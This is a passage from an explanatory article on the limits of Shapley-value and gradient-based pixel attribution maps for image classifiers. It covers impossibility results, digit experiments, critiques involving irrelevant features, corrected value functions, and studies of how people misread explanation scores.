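Networks 1 to 3 give the pixel the same score but respond differently. Network 4 responds like network 1 but gives the pixel a different score. The theorem extends this to whole maps. For any two kinds of behaviour near the image, there are two possible networks that give the pixel the same score, one showing the first kind and the other showing the second.

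Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the scores whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers the output. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest chance of answering "raises" across all networks whose output rises. Its specificity is its lowest chance of answering "lowers" across all networks whose output falls. The theorem states that the two add up to at most 1, so by this measure no rule is better than random guessing. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "raises" achieves 1 + 0.

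The theorem describes the worst case among all the networks the user cannot rule out, so it does not imply that the scores of a particular trained network are misleading half the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two tasks. One is recourse, which means finding out whether to increase or decrease a feature to get a better result. The other is detecting spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not influence the diagnosis. For small enough changes, the plain gradient solves the watermark task because it measures the slope at the image. Complete methods instead explain the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a baseline, which may be far from the image.

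Kumar and colleagues had already given a simple example of the recourse problem. If the output is 2 − (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup> and *x* follows a standard normal distribution, a person with *x* = 1 gets a score of +2. The output is already at its maximum, so a higher *x* would lower it, although the positive score might suggest otherwise.

#### Tests on digits

Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten convolutional networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with average accuracies of 99%, 90% and 80%. They took 20 test images and a sample of 10 pixels, varied one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the network's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing on both tasks.

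These results don't show how well exact pixel scores would do, because the researchers approximated SHAP by hiding groups of pixels and the scores were not converged values for single pixels. The plain gradient, LIME and a smoothed gradient also did little better than guessing on images, although the theorem does not apply to them, so completeness and linearity cannot fully explain the poor performance. Changes smaller than about 1% of a pixel's range often left the computed outputs unchanged, so rounding may also have affected the measured responses.

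Their alternative is to change the pixel and test the network's response directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the pixel's brightness, and the aim is to detect an effect of at least 0.01 within a brightness range of 0.05. By their formula, five random trial values detect it with 92% probability and no false alarms. Testing all 784 pixels separately would take about as many evaluations as five orderings. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels changed together, and ten pixels need about 20,000.

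#### What the theorem leaves open

Schut and colleagues reply that the theorem concerns particular tasks, and that their method, though complete and linear, did better than its competitors on the deletion curve. The reply is fair, but it supports only a limited use of the maps, because the test replaced pixels with the same baseline that the map used. A black-baseline map can help to find pixels that lower the output when set to black, but it is unreliable for predicting what happens if a pixel becomes slightly brighter.

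Knowing more about the network can make a map more informative. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) compares the set of all models that agree with a prediction to the subset that also shares its explanation. It calls the explanation informative if the subset is less complex, meaning that its members are less able to fit random noise. By this standard, SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth.

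Günther and colleagues study tabular data, and their result for SHAP is not about convolutional networks. It does suggest publishing a limit on the model's complexity along with the explanation. They also propose explanations with a guarantee for a whole neighbourhood of the input.

### Objections to the division of credit

Duplicating information in the data can also change Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues showed this for conditional removal by adding an exact copy of a feature. Suppose the output is 0 with nothing visible, 0.2 with only pixel *a*, 0.3 with only *b*, and 0.9 with both. The Shapley values of *a* and *b* are then 0.4 and 0.5. If the image also contains a third pixel that always equals *b*, the prediction and the information in the image stay the same, but the value of *a* rises to 0.47, and *b* and its copy split 0.43 equally.

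The pixels of a wide stroke are nearly copies of one another, so how credit is divided between a wide stroke and a fine detail may depend partly on the thickness of the pen. Merging each stroke into one player would avoid this, but someone would have to decide where one stroke ends and the next begins.

They also object that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. A Shapley map compares the output with *v*(∅), which may not correspond to any real case. With splicing, *v*(∅) is about 0.1 for each class if the network recognises most digits and the classes are equally common, but few real digits get a probability of 0.1 for every class. To explain why the output favours an 8 over a 3, one can subtract the map for 3 from the map for 8, as in the test of turning an 8 into a 3. By linearity, the resulting map divides the difference between the two outputs among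 the pixels, though still relative to the same empty image.

#### Irrelevant features with higher scores

Huang and Marques-Silva object to exact Shapley values even when the features are independent. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples in which a feature irrelevant to a prediction scores higher than a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the objection to models with numerical outputs.

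This definition of relevance comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set with no unnecessary members, and irrelevant otherwise.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with two features, which we can treat as pixels.

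| First pixel | Second pixel | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | −0.5 |
| Black | White | 1.5 |
| White | Black | 1 |
| White | White (the explained image) | 1 |

As long as the first pixel is white, the output is 1, so the second pixel is irrelevant. If missing pixels are black or white with equal chance, the average output is 0.75 with both missing, 1 with only the first present and 1.25 with only the second present. Adding the first pixel raises the average by 0.25 if the second is missing and lowers it by 0.25 if the second is present, so its Shapley value is 0. Adding the second pixel raises the average by 0.5 if the first is missing and does not change it if the first is present, so its Shapley value is 0.25. With a black baseline, the values are 0.5 and 1, so the irrelevant pixel still ranks higher.

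Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, looked for such cases in two published decision trees, with nine and six features. In 151 of 768 possible inputs for one tree, and 82 of 486 for the other, at least one irrelevant feature had a score larger in magnitude than that of a relevant one. In five models built from public datasets, the share of such inputs ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. These calculations treat all combinations of feature values as equally likely. For digits, that would mean filling in missing pixels with random noise, so the percentages do not apply to pixel maps.

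Huang and Marques-Silva reject the reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. They see no meaning of "importance" under which such scores would not mislead people, and they point out that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had promised a score of zero for features without influence.

The example supports only part of this criticism. The second pixel cannot change the output while the first is white, but it does change the output when the first is missing, and Shapley's formula includes both situations. The second pixel's score is correct as a division of credit over all coalitions, and is misleading only if someone reads it as the pixel's power to change this particular prediction.

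#### Changing the value function

The critics no longer blame Shapley's formula, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem entirely to the value function. In one replacement, Létoffé and colleagues set *v*(*S*) to 1 if the features in *S* guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. The first pixel in the example then scores 1 and the second 0. They prove that a feature scores 0 under this value function exactly when it is irrelevant. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the resulting scores "corrected SHAP scores" and describes practical ways to compute them.

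For a digit network, evaluating each coalition would require proving that no setting of the missing pixels can change the predicted class. Computing the scores is NP-hard even for the decomposable and deterministic circuits whose ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time. The maps may also be uninformative. If a few unusual pixel values are nearly always enough to change the class, *v* stays at 0 until almost every pixel is present. In the extreme case, only the full image guarantees the class, and each pixel scores 1/784.

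Another change needs less computation. It keeps the usual averaging but replaces the output with 1 if the predicted class stays the same and 0 otherwise. Létoffé and colleagues tested this on six small decision trees for which the ordinary SHAP software ranked features wrongly in 43 of 112 cases. The modified version made no such errors, although they acknowledge that it comes without a guarantee. It would be easy to apply to digits because it needs no extra evaluations. But it ignores any change in probability that leaves the predicted class the same, such as a fall from 0.97 to 0.60.

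### How people read the scores

Even a correct map can mislead someone who misunderstands what it measures. Kaur and co-workers (2020) observed and surveyed data scientists who used SHAP and another explanation tool. Kumar and colleagues report that many of these participants misunderstood what the SHAP analysis represented but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

People also tend to trust scores that match their expectations. In fieldwork at a company, Passi and Jackson (2018) saw managers judge a model useful because its most important features agreed with their business intuition. When some features did not fit that intuition, a data scientist told them that such models use complex mathematics to reveal things people may not know or fully understand. The scores could support confidence in the model whether or not they matched what the managers expected.

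Choosing among methods can make this tendency worse, because someone who tries several can easily keep the map that looks most convincing. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Experiments have not shown that explanations reliably help people judge predictions. Weerts et al. (2019) found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether a prediction was correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. (2018) found that people who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

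These studies used models of tabular data, so they do not measure how people read pixel maps. People may be more likely to misread maps of digits, because a map that shows the outline of an 8 looks plausible even if its scores are wrong. An experiment could measure misreading by showing people a digit and its map and asking them to predict how the network's output would change if a stroke were removed or a gap were closed. Running the network once on the edited image would give the correct answer, and comparison with a control group that saw only the digit would show whether the map helped.
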